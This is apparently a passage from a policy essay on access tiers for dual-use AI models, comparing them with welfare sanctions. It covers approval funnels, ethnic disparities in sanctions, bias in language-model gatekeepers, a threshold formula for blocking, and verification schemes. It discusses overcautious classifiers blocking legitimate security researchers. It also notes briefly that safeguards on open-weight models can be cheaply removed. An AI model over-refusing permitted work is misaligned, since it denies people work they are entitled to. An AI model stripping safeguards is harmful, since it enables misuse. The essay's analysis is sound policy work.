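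No one can tell from the approval rate which of these people a company is losing. The following numbers are invented. They cover one year for 10,000 security professionals whose legitimate work needs a special tier.

| Stage (invented figures) | People left | Share who got past this stage | Share of the original 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the tier for legitimate work | 10,000 | – | 100% |
| Know that it exists | 6,000 | 60% | 60% |
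| Start an application | 3,000 | 50% | 30% |
| Finish it | 2,400 | 80% | 24% |
| Win approval | 2,160 | 90% | 21.6% |
| Still have working access after a year | 1,800 | 83% | 18% |

The company could accurately announce that it approves 90% of legitimate applicants, even though take-up is only 18%. Of the 8,200 people who go without access, the company refused only 240, or about 3%.

If the company approved everyone who finished, 200 more people would have access at the end of the year. If it raised awareness from 60% to 80% and the newly informed people behaved like the others, 600 more would. The approval rate can also rise while the scheme gets worse. If the company demanded an extra document, so that only 1,800 people finished instead of 2,400, and then approved 95% of them, the approval rate would rise by five points but the number of approved people would fall from 2,160 to 1,710.

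A company already holds most of the data for the middle of this funnel. It can count how many blocked users see the link to the form, click it, start the form, finish it and get a reply. It can also check whether approved people use their access, because approval is often not the last step. On most products, Anthropic's customers must activate access themselves by assigning it to the right role, workspace or linked account, and a workspace that doesn't meet the security requirements stays inactive. Lavinda's 25 awarded seats would count as approved but unused, because the university had not yet cleared students to use them.

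People who have never heard of a program are harder to count because they don't appear in its records. The company would have to ask outsiders, for instance by surveying a random sample of people with an offensive security certification about whether their work needs this kind of access and whether they know a program offers it.

The company also has to separate honest people who gave up from attackers who were deterred, and it could adapt the design of the SNAP experiment to do so. It could randomly pick half of the people who started an application but didn't finish, and offer them help from a member of staff. If the helped group ended up with 100 more approvals per 1,000 people than the unhelped group, the form had been keeping out at least that many applicants whom the company considers legitimate. Comparing later misuse by the two groups would show whether the form had also been keeping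 out people who would misuse the model.

### What blocked researchers report

The following accounts, from three sets of users, can show how people get through or get stuck but not how often this happens.

Helton, who had asked about git, registered in April 2026 and was approved for dual-use work a few days later. That spring, Claude refused to help the writer of the security newsletter AppSec Santa take apart a worm, a type of self-spreading malware, that searched for login details of AI coding tools, including Claude's. The writer applied at noon, citing published research on the worm, and was approved even faster, at 3:27 p.m. Claude then gave a full technical answer to the same question.

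Both cases suggest that the process was quick for people who could point to their work. But both writers persisted and had somewhere to publish the story. Someone who was blocked once and switched to another tool is much less likely to write about it. Both writers also applied when the program had a single level of access. Anthropic's current targets are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but the company doesn't say how long applicants have actually waited.

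Developers using Cursor, a coding tool that runs models from other companies, tried to apply to the program but got stuck. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one of them wrote that most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 for a security product were blocked. Anthropic's form referred them to Cursor, which replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to large corporate customers first. Neither company's count of refusals would necessarily include these developers. Anthropic's rules from October 2026 do provide a route for users of such platforms, but the platform must first supply an enrollment link.

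Other people may meet every professional requirement and still decide not to apply because of the conditions. Anthropic's program isn't available on the free plan, and subscribers to Pro, the cheapest eligible plan, can use the Mythos models only by buying usage credits on top of the subscription. OpenAI's rule about hardware security keys adds another expense. These amounts are trivial for a company, but an unpaid open-source maintainer has to pay them personally.

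Everyone in Anthropic's program must also let the company retain data to monitor for misuse, unless their organization already has an exemption. A consultant whose contracts forbid sharing client material with outsiders may have to refuse. Anthropic is preparing an option for eligible organizations to keep the data in cloud storage they control. Approval covers work on a firm's own systems and independent bug hunting, but security work for customers, like the consultant's, needs a separate application for each service, which takes about a week.

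It would be useful to know what people do when they give up. The block message Helton received told users who kept seeing refusals to switch to an older Claude model. Anthropic can count how many do that, but it can't see who moves to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. A survey would have to ask security researchers and biologists what they did after their last blocked request, and whether the substitute was good enough. A researcher who dropped a project lost much more than one who spent an afternoon finding an equally good model.

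From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model. Some approved users will lose access that day because they haven't changed their setup. Anthropic will be able to count them. If it publishes how many lost access and how many had it back a month later, outsiders could see how one change in requirements affects people the company has already judged legitimate.

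## Unequal effects by ethnicity, nationality, disability and status

A single written rule can produce unequal results in three ways. Officials may judge two people differently for doing the same thing. The rule may be harder for some people to follow, such as someone with a chronic illness who must attend as many appointments as everyone else. And the same mistake may do more damage to one person than to another. These problems need different remedies. Stricter guidance can make officials more consistent, but it won't help people who can't meet the rule or families who can't buy food after a penalty.

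### The same missed interview under two names

The clearest evidence of biased judgment comes from Florida, which uses the strictest type of sanction in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main US cash benefit for poor parents. A first breach stops the whole family's money. In *Deciding to discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) gave Florida case managers two invented cases in an online survey and asked whether they would impose a sanction.

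In one case, a single mother of two had skipped a job interview with a house-cleaning service because she had heard a better job might open up elsewhere. The researchers randomly named her Emily O'Brien or Lakisha Williams, to suggest a white or a Black woman. They also randomly included or left out a sentence saying she had been sanctioned two months earlier. In the other case, a mother had missed a week of community service because she no longer trusted her childcare provider. Her name was Emily O'Brien or Sonya Perez, and she either had one child or had four and was pregnant.

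*Sanctions and Welfare Reform* (Fording, Schram and Soss, 2008) estimated how likely a typical case manager was to sanction each version of the client.

| Invented client | Without the discrediting detail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interview, Emily O'Brien | 67% | 75% |
| Missed interview, Lakisha Williams | 66% | 97% |
| Missed community service, Emily O'Brien | 14% | 21% |
| Missed community service, Sonya Perez | 39% | 47% |

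An earlier sanction made a new one almost certain for Lakisha Williams, but for Emily O'Brien it made only a small difference that could have been due to chance. Soss explains on The Society Pages, a sociology website, that Florida's guidelines told case managers to consider only the client's current conduct, so neither the name nor the earlier sanction should have mattered.

The researchers concluded that a discrediting detail activates a stereotype about minority clients. This explanation fits the Black client better than the Latina one, because having four children raised the estimates for Emily O'Brien and Sonya Perez by about the same amount, and most of the gap between them existed without that detail. Each analysis used only about 95 case managers, or roughly two dozen per version, so the true figure for Lakisha Williams could be well below 97%. White case managers were no more likely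 than their colleagues to sanction minority clients, which suggests that hiring a more diverse staff would not remove the bias. Case managers with more than two years' experience sanctioned less in both cases.

State records support the result for Black clients. Among women who returned to TANF for a second period, Black clients without an earlier sanction were sanctioned at a rate about 15% higher than similar white clients, and the gap was about 25% among those with an earlier sanction. Hispanic clients were no more likely than white clients to be sanctioned, however many children they had. The records can't show whether the women behaved the same way, but the experiment held behavior constant.

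How much race matters also seems to depend on who runs the program. *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment* (Fording, Soss and Schram, 2011) found that race affected sanctions, depending on local politics, in states where local governments administer TANF, but found no relationship in more centralized states. Centralized states may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. An AI company with a single review team and published criteria resembles a centralized state, but it becomes more like a decentralized one when it lets employers and software platforms decide who may enroll.

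British work coaches have discretion too. According to DWP research summarized by Webster, coaches in a pilot that required daily jobcentre visits applied the guidance on missed appointments inconsistently and were sometimes reluctant to sanction people. The research does not report which claimants benefited from that reluctance.

### Sanction rates by ethnic group in Britain

DWP first published sanctions figures by ethnicity in 2024. Disability Rights UK's *Benefit Sanctions More Likely For Black and Minority Ethnic Claimants* reported from those figures that Black claimants were 58% more likely than white claimants to receive a sanction, people of mixed ethnicity 72% more likely and Asian claimants 5% more likely. Six months later, DWP published a new analysis in which the gap between Black and white claimants had almost disappeared.

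The results differ mainly because the two comparisons covered different people. The first covered everyone on Universal Credit, including people whom DWP can't sanction because it sets them no requirements. The second covered only claimants in groups that DWP can sanction. Multiplying DWP's May 2025 sanction rates by the Public Law Project's figures for the share of each ethnic group that falls in those groups shows how both results can be right.

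| Ethnic group | Share whom DWP can sanction | Share of those serving a sanction | Approximate share of all claimants serving a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Black | 38.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Mixed | 33.6% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Asian | 33.6% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Other | 37.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

Among claimants who could receive a sanction, Black and white people were equally likely to be serving one. Among all claimants, Black people were about 60% more likely to be serving one, because DWP requires a far larger share of them to look for work. Webster advised readers to disregard the earlier figures for all claimants. This is good advice when asking whether jobcentres punish similar people differently, but those figures still show who loses money.

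The inequality therefore arises mostly when DWP decides what to require of each person. In July 2025, 33.3% of Black claimants had to search for work, compared with 16.7% of white claimants, and 28.5% of Black claimants had no work requirements, compared with 47.4% of white claimants. Differences in age, health, earnings and caring duties probably explain some of this. The gap would also widen if some groups found it harder to get DWP to accept that they are ill, but the published statistics can't show whether this happens.

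The pattern had changed little by November 2025. Among claimants who could receive a sanction, people of mixed ethnicity were 24% more likely than white people to be serving one, Black people were 3% more likely, and Asian people were 23% less likely (The Canary, 2026).

Even with the right denominator, these rates don't show how often people in each group missed appointments. DWP's system doesn't record the cases in which a decision maker chose not to impose a sanction, so nobody can check whether decision makers accept the same excuse more readily from one group than from another. The rate also counts people serving a sanction on a particular day, so it rises when sanctions last longer as well as when there are more of them. It is much higher for younger claimants, at 10.9% for those aged 20 to 24 and 2.4% for those aged 50 to 54 in November 2024. If people of mixed ethnicity are younger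 on average, that could account for much of their higher rate. The ethnicity data come from an optional survey that 20% to 30% of claimants don't answer.

DWP treats a difference as notable only if it is statistically significant and a group's rate is less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the rate for white people. The rate for people of mixed ethnicity was notable in February 2025, at 1.27 times the white rate, but not in May, at 1.22 times. A cut-off like this is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it is not a test of whether a 22% difference is fair.

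In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the government why sanction rates vary by ethnicity and region. DWP had been publishing the rates for a year, but the minister, Sherlock (2026), replied in *Social Security Benefits* that "no formal assessment has been made". DWP was expanding its statistics to allow one.

Counts by nationality are even easier to misread. In December 2025 the Centre for Migration Control published figures, without giving a source, showing that DWP had imposed 198,771 sanctions on migrants between January 2023 and April 2025. The Telegraph ran the story with a politician's comment that migrants were refusing to play by the rules. The total was 14.6% of all sanctions, and about 15% of Universal Credit recipients in March 2025 were neither British nor Irish, so Webster saw no sign at first glance that migrants differed from other claimants. That comparison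 is rough because it includes recipients whom DWP cannot sanction.

### Illness and disability

British evidence on disability is thinner. Webster's list of the sanctions breakdowns DWP regularly publishes includes age, gender and ethnicity but not disability, so the comparison above cannot be repeated for disabled claimants. DWP does not sanction people it accepts are too ill for any work requirement, so the ill claimants at risk are those whose illness it has not yet assessed or does not consider serious enough.

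Illness or disability can make an ordinary requirement much harder to meet. Some claimants in the Birmingham and Coventry study missed appointments because they were in hospital. In October 2025 the MP Josh Babarinde told parliament about a neurodiverse claimant whom the safeguards had failed to protect. These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

A DWP survey of 3,401 people claiming benefits because of illness or disability, summarized by Webster, suggests that the threat of losing money can also discourage them from trying to work. Among those out of work who had not ruled out a job, 60% worried that DWP would make them look for unsuitable work, and half feared they wouldn't get their benefits back if a job didn't work out. Two in five of all respondents were on a waiting list for treatment. Only 21% of the people contacted replied, and although DWP adjusted the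 results, those who didn't reply may have different worries.

The National Audit Office found that sanctions increased employment among ordinary job seekers but reduced it among ill and disabled claimants. This is the best British evidence that the same penalty can harm some people more than others. A Danish study of randomized trials by Baekgaard and co-authors, also in Webster's summary, found a similar split for employment programs. Ten years later, the programs had raised employment among people with more resources but had not helped those with the fewest, who were taking more antidepressants. The trials tested programs, not benefit cuts, but they also suggest that an average effect can hide harm to the people least able to cope.

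### Where AI access rules fall unequally

Most of the known inequality in AI access comes from the written requirements, which some honest people can't meet.

| Who is at a disadvantage | Requirement that causes it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security testers | The highest tiers accept only organizations | Join or start a firm |
| Early-career researchers | Professional credentials, or a principal investigator who applies | Build a record, or persuade a supervisor |
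| People in unsupported countries | Location | Nothing, short of moving |
| People without an accepted document | A physical government photo ID | Obtain one, if their government issues it to them |

Credit for finding a vulnerability helps a firm qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but proving that a vulnerability is serious often requires writing an exploit, which is part of what that tier unlocks. Early-career testers can still write exploits by hand or with another company's model, so this circular requirement slows them down more than it shuts them out. It also favors people who built their reputations before the tiers existed. In science, a student's access can depend on whether a supervisor has time to apply and whether the university approves.

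Rules based on location or nationality, like the US order of June 2026, exclude defenders along with attackers, because hospitals and banks in the excluded countries need to protect much of the same software as everyone else. Face matching makes more errors for some groups than for others, so an apparently neutral identity check is harder for some people to pass. There seem to be no figures on how disabled users fare in these checks, though a blind person or someone with a tremor may struggle to photograph a document clearly.

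The same wrongful ban can harm one person far more than another. A large company usually has contracts with several AI providers and someone to call when an account closes. A freelancer may have only one account and a client waiting. A blind programmer who uses a model to describe diagrams may be unable to do part of the job without it. An AI provider that reviews appeals in the order they arrive treats these users equally but leaves some of them much worse off while they wait.

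### When a language model is the gatekeeper

Biased judgment in AI access is harder to observe from outside, but an experiment by AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) suggests what to look for if companies let models screen or rank applications. In *Need or Reputation?*, they told five language models to act as a professor who had received email requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

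In a pilot, each model considered one request at a time and approved every one, wherever the sender came from. The researchers then made the models choose between two people of the same academic rank, one from the Global North (mostly rich Western countries) and one from the Global South. They paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern ones and listed every pair in both orders. They ran 307,200 prompts in all.

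| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimated share if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large commercial models mostly favored people from poorer countries. They often chose applicants from Ethiopia and Rwanda but seldom from Qatar, a rich country on the southern list. Llama and Gemma, small models that can run on a laptop, favored the North regardless of the countries' incomes. Their choices also depended heavily on the order of the names. Llama chose the first person listed in 95% of prompts when that person was from the North and in 55% when that person was from the South. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of prompts, usually on the grounds that a decision based only on nationality would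 be discriminatory, but it made such decisions in nearly all the others.

In a separate test with four people of different academic rank, most models preferred doctoral candidates. GPT-4o chose the doctoral candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. The models almost never chose undergraduates unless the prompt listed them first. Claude usually chose the tenured professor when asked for a CV. The reasons the models gave for choosing professors included accountability and ethical oversight, which an AI company also looks for when deciding whom to trust with a dangerous capability. The prompts gave a reason for the undergraduate's and the doctoral candidate's work but not for the others', which may have helped the doctoral candidates.

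Human gatekeepers have shown different biases. In an earlier study by Ibrahim and co-authors, on which AlDahoul and colleagues based theirs, academics were less likely to send a paywalled article to someone with a Nigerian or Pakistani name than to someone with a German one. An invented Pakistani student who emailed to ask for data got more replies as a student at New York University than as one at a university in Lahore.

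The results don't predict which way a model would lean when reviewing applications for security access. Sharing an article brings up the applicant's need, but a request for attack tools suggests danger, so the same country name might count against the applicant. The researchers also gave the models almost no information about each person's project, and strong evidence might outweigh nationality. Some of the models were old by 2026. The pilot is the most useful warning for AI companies, because a company that tested its automated reviewer on one application at a time might see no bias and then use the same reviewer to decide which applications a busy team should read first.

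An automated reviewer would at least be easier to test than a human one. Schram and colleagues could test about a hundred case managers on only two invented cases. A company can run its model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's country or rank, and repeat the test whenever it updates the model.

### A minimal disparity audit

AI companies publish very little that would allow outsiders to find these inequalities. Anthropic does not break down its totals of bans, appeals and reversals by country. OpenAI's yearly reports under the Digital Services Act cover the EU. Neither company seems to publish application or approval numbers for its security or life-science programs by country, type of applicant or any other group. DWP publishes far more, though its ethnicity figures are imperfect.

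A company could begin by comparing four measures across groups it can already identify, such as individuals and organizations, different countries, and academic and commercial applicants.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved applications as a share of completed ones | Groups differ in how many people qualify, and dropouts don't appear |
| Error rate | Qualified applicants whom the company rejected, as a share of all qualified applicants | It depends on how well the company rechecks its decisions |
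| Reversal rate | Reversed decisions as a share of those appealed, alongside the share appealed | Groups differ in who appeals |
| Review time | Median wait, and the share waiting longer than the target | Cases still open disappear if the company counts only finished ones |

The error rate takes the most work to measure. The company has to draw a random sample of approved and rejected applications from each group, remove names and countries, and have reviewers decide each one again without knowing the first result. The following figures are invented.

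| | Organizations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to the recheck | 900 | 600 |
| Qualified but rejected | 45 (5%) | 90 (15%) |
| Unqualified but approved | 5 | 20 |
| Approved in total | 860 (86%) | 530 (53%) |

The approval rate for individuals is 33 points lower than for organizations. If reviewers had wrongly rejected qualified individuals at the same rate as qualified organizations, they would have approved 590 individuals, or 59%. Worse judgment therefore accounts for only 6 of the 33 points. The other 27 exist because fewer individuals meet the requirements, which better reviewers can't change. To narrow that part of the gap, the company would have to examine whether each requirement is necessary, for example by checking whether approved applicants who barely met it later misused the model more often than those who met it easily.

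Small groups will limit what an audit can show. If a company approves 90 of 100 applicants from one country and 80 of 100 from another, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so almost all of it could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants from each country, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Most countries will never have that many applicants to a specialist program, so the company would need to combine several years of data or group similar countries.

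If the company borrows DWP's band of 0.8 to 1.25, the result also depends on which rates it compares. Suppose it approves 95% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.95, which is inside the band, but the ratio of the rejection rates, 10% to 5%, is 2, which is outside it. The company could choose whichever ratio looked better, so it should publish the underlying counts.

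A company can't detect ethnic or disability bias from country and applicant type. It could ask about ethnicity and disability in a voluntary survey, as DWP does for ethnicity, but applicants might reasonably hesitate to tell the firm that is judging them, and those who answered might not be typical. Testing reviewers with matched applications avoids these problems because the applicants are invented.

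None of these measures captures how much an error harmed the person. To find out, the company would have to contact a sample of people whose bans or rejections it later reversed and ask how long they lacked access, what work they lost and whether they had a substitute. The answers could help it decide whose appeals to read first.

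## Weighing wrongful exclusion against prevented misuse

Stricter restrictions on an AI model prevent more misuse but also wrongly exclude more people. Benefit offices face the same tradeoff, but a mistaken benefit payment is much less dangerous than giving a powerful model to someone who might use it to start an epidemic. How many wrongful exclusions a company should accept depends on how much harm its restrictions prevent.

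### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a company has to answer or block a request, and it can estimate four things:

- p, the probability that the user intends misuse;
- L, the loss from blocking a legitimate user, including losses to people who depend on that user's work;
- H, the harm from misuse;
- s, the share of that harm that the block really prevents, which is less than 1 if the user can get similar help elsewhere.

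On average, blocking costs (1 − p) × L and prevents harm worth p × s × H. The prevented harm is larger when

p > L/(L + sH)

If L = 1, H = 99 and the block prevents all of the harm (s = 1), the threshold is 1%. If the user can get enough help elsewhere that the block prevents only a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

Doctors have a rule of the same form. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) calculates how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. The threshold is 1/(1 + b), where b is the benefit of treating a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. In the AI case, the misuser corresponds to the sick patient and the block to the drug. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the drug's effectiveness,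 which corresponds to s. In this version, a drug that is half as effective needs twice as high a probability of disease to be worth giving. Clinical trials can measure a drug's benefits and harms, but AI companies have to guess most of the equivalent quantities.

In the earlier example of a million users, the detector flagged 990 abusers and 9,990 innocent people, so a flagged user had a 9% chance of being an abuser. With L = 1, H = 99 and s = 1, the company should block them all, because the blocks would prevent harm worth 98,010 and impose a loss of 9,990 on innocent people. If s is 0.1, the same blocks prevent harm worth only 9,801, slightly less than the loss they impose. So a false discovery rate of 91% doesn't by itself show that a restriction is wrong.

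Catastrophic harm favors much wider blocking. If H is a million times L, the threshold for blocking is about one in a million when s = 1 and one in 100,000 when s = 0.1. In the example, one user in 1,000 was an abuser, which is above both thresholds, so the company should block everybody, flagged or not. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Fable 5's first biology classifier, but kept L small by sending questions to a weaker model.

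The weak point of this argument is the estimate of H, because a company that imagines a large enough disaster can justify blocking almost anyone. H should be the average harm over all attempts, most of which would fail. If a successful attack is a million times worse than a wrongful block but only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, H is 100 and the threshold is back at about 1%.

### What a blocked user can do instead

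How much a block prevents depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to Epoch AI's measurements in *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity in October 2026. In May, open-weight models were about four months behind in general ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a similar estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity from the UK government's AI security institute.

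These substitutes are good enough to do damage. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in their cybersecurity comparison, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a downloaded model's safeguards are much easier to remove than a hosted model's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large open model for under $200 of computing.

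A block in cybersecurity, then, delays a patient and skilled attacker by perhaps half a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the value of such a delay. In the model, attackers and defenders who lack the restricted system each find a substitute after a random time. In the main scenario, whose numbers are illustrative, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average and ordinary defenders about 1.4 years. When near-term access counts more than distant access, the restriction in this scenario removes about 27% of the attackers' access and 33% of the defenders', so it hurts the people it is meant to protect more than its targets. An amateur who cannot get or run a substitute loses nearly all access, so s can be close to 1 for an amateur and small for a state agency.

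Some restrictions give selected defenders a head start to fix their systems first. The length of the head start is a poor guide to whether this works. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to put the model to use, while attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute. With a one-year head start, a given defender has about an 11% chance of being ready first, and a longer head start would not raise that chance above 11%.

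Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in 38.2% of cases in the quarter of combinations with the most opportunistic misuse, but in only 2.5% in the quarter with the least. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary.

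Substitutes help honest users as well as attackers, which complicates the usual argument that blocking is pointless when other models exist. If a blocked professional can do nine-tenths of the work elsewhere, L falls from 1 to 0.1. If the attacker can do the same, s also falls to 0.1, and the threshold is still 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), or 1%. The threshold rises only if attackers can replace the model more easily than honest users can. But when both can replace it, blocking prevents less misuse and harms honest users less, so the cost of running the screening, which the formula leaves out, matters more.

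### How welfare differs, and which way it cuts

A claimant who loses a benefit may be unable to buy food, whereas most people blocked from an AI model lose a convenience. L is therefore usually smaller for AI, which favors blocking more readily. There are exceptions, such as a freelancer whose livelihood depends on one model. Other people can also bear part of L, such as patients whose records stay exposed because an AI company blocked their hospital's security tester.

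Welfare and AI access differ most in H. A benefit cheat mostly costs the public money. If a mistaken £300 payment costs taxpayers £300, and wrongly withholding £300 hurts a poor claimant at least as much, then L is at least as large as H and the threshold is at least 50%. Deterrence might justify a lower figure, but a benefit office should rarely punish people on mere suspicion. Someone who misuses an AI model may injure people who never dealt with the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, singles out biology because defense is especially difficult, contagion can multiply the harm and the barrier to entry is fairly low. A state can also repay a wrongly sanctioned claimant, at least partly, but nobody can undo an epidemic. These differences support stricter rules for AI than for welfare, but only where such harm is plausible, and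 they don't justify treating a suspected spammer like a suspected weapons maker.

Governments owe legal duties to welfare claimants, while companies can mostly choose their customers. This freedom leaves room for bias, because a company takes much of the blame for an attack while the innocent user bears most of the loss from a wrongful block. If the company counts all of the harm from an attack (H) but only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block (L), its threshold in the original example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it blocks far too many people. Lost sales push the other way, but an independent researcher on a cheap subscription brings in very little. The weaker legal position of AI users is therefore a reason for outside checks on companies, even if it leaves users with fewer claims in court.

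A welfare claimant can't switch to another state, but an AI user can usually switch to another company, which normally makes a wrongful block less serious. Switching helps less at the frontier. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of spending on API access to models in 2025. If the three apply similar checks, someone who wrongly fails one may fail them all. In the last days of June 2026, US government restrictions kept both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the general public, so switching between their developers didn't help.

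### The case for verified access

Supporters of verification argue that companies make bad decisions because they know too little about who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several that look ordinary, and a classifier that reads one request at a time will probably allow them.

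Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each. In the example, basic biology needs no proof, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need an identity check, and questions like the one about surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. The model refuses requests in the restricted categories from unverified users. When the classifier can't confidently categorize a request, the model could answer it and the company could log and review the exchange.

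Verification looks like a pure gain for requests that a company already refuses, because users can accept the refusal as before or verify themselves and get an answer. Wybitul concedes that extending verification to requests the company now answers would burden users, but thinks the burden is small in pathogen biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, while an existing classifier already mistakenly refuses about 0.5% of harmless requests. But most of the burden would fall on specialists such as virologists, as it does with classifier errors.

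Verification can also hurt honest people who stay unverified. Suppose 10,000 people ask questions in some field, and 50 of them (0.5%) intend misuse. If the company's rule is to block a group when more than 1% of its members intend misuse, it should answer them all. It then offers verification, and 8,000 of the honest people complete it. The remaining 2,000 still include all 50 misusers, whose share has risen to 2.5%, so under the rule the company should block all 2,000. The 1,950 honest people among them have done nothing different, and may have lacked an accepted document or never heard of the scheme. These figures are invented, but the share of misusers among unverified people will rise in any scheme where honest people verify more readily than attackers.

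*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests vetting users with evidence that more people could supply. A company would ask for identification, check terrorist lists and press reports, and look for a record of safe requests. Most current programs don't accept good conduct as proof. Accepting it would help skilled testers who work alone, but not newcomers, and an attacker could build a clean record or buy an account that has one. The paper therefore proposes that companies keep checking whether users' requests match their stated purpose and watch for changes such as a new account owner or a sudden jump in use.

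Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks, and that certificates aren't available everywhere. Wybitul proposes privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for people who face structural barriers. But manual approval is expensive, and evidence from welfare systems suggests that many of the people it is meant for would never request it.

### Who should choose the customers

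One can accept tiered access and still object to how companies and governments run it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the British defense think tank RUSI agrees that there are good reasons to vet people before giving them the strongest models. But she objects that each company sets its own tiers, without shared criteria or a clear remedy for people denied access.

Hurel thinks government gatekeeping is worse in one respect. In June 2026, a US executive order created a voluntary scheme under which officials may examine a new model before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, so outsiders can't check how officials apply it. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models, but under published legal powers. Hurel warns that a company negotiating alone with a government can do little to resist pressure. She also argues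 that foreign users who can lose access to a model overnight will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If so, strict gatekeeping will slowly lower s by increasing demand for substitutes.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners at the government's request. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such approval should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from the businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was not sustainable. OpenAI wants to sell its models widely and runs its own approval scheme, so it objects mainly to the government choosing the customers. The objection is still a good one, because a list of approved customers involves no judgment about how dangerous anyone else is.

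Being on such a list is also worth money, so companies have a reason to lobby for a place. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the White House's "trusted partner" program, which gives companies early access to unreleased models, as possibly one of the most sought-after opportunities in corporate America. It also reported confusion about the program outside the administration.

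Hurel proposes shared, published standards. Because standards take years, she suggests starting with a common vocabulary and published criteria for what makes someone a trusted partner. Toh and Jain go further and want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the access tiers instead of developers. They propose anonymous access to modest models, registration for stronger ones and vetting for the most capable, though they admit this would not eliminate misuse. Public control would make rights of appeal easier to establish, but government systems also make errors, as Robodebt and Michigan's fraud computer did. Shared standards also have a drawback that Hurel doesn't discuss. When companies judge differently, someone wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another, but a flaw in a common standard would exclude that person everywhere.

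### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan worry less about excessive caution than about companies using their control over access to harm competitors. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, though the acquisition never went through. Less than a month after those reports, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

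One draft law would bar model providers from discriminating unreasonably among customers in similar situations in price, access, speed or quality, and would require them to publish their policies on denying service. The United States has imposed similar duties not to discriminate on telephone companies and banks, and English courts have applied them to inns since at least the 14th century.

This proposal is compatible with most restrictions that safety advocates want. It allows different tiers at different prices and makes exceptions for security risks, fraud, illegal activity and people on government sanctions lists. It is hard to decide who is "similarly situated". An independent tester and an employee of a large firm may be equally skilled and honest, but the AI company has more evidence about the employee. Under the blocking rule, it may treat them differently only if that evidence changes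 the probability or harm of misuse. A regulator would have to check this, because a company could otherwise describe an unwelcome competitor as a security risk. Anthropic didn't do that to Windsurf, as it gave capacity and competition as its reasons.

### The errors each design leaves

Companies can respond to possible misuse in at least four ways, and they often combine them.

| Design | Honest people it still hurts | Misuse it still lets through |
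|---|---|---|
| Request-level fallback | Specialists whose questions nearly all trigger the classifier | Harm that the weaker model can help with, and requests that look harmless |
| Verified tiers | People who can't prove their status or never apply | Verified people who turn malicious, and stolen accounts |
| Monitoring with later review | People whom reviewers misjudge, and anyone who needs confidentiality | Whatever happens before the review |
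| Bans with independent appeal | Innocent users who wait for a decision or never appeal | People who return under another name or use another model |

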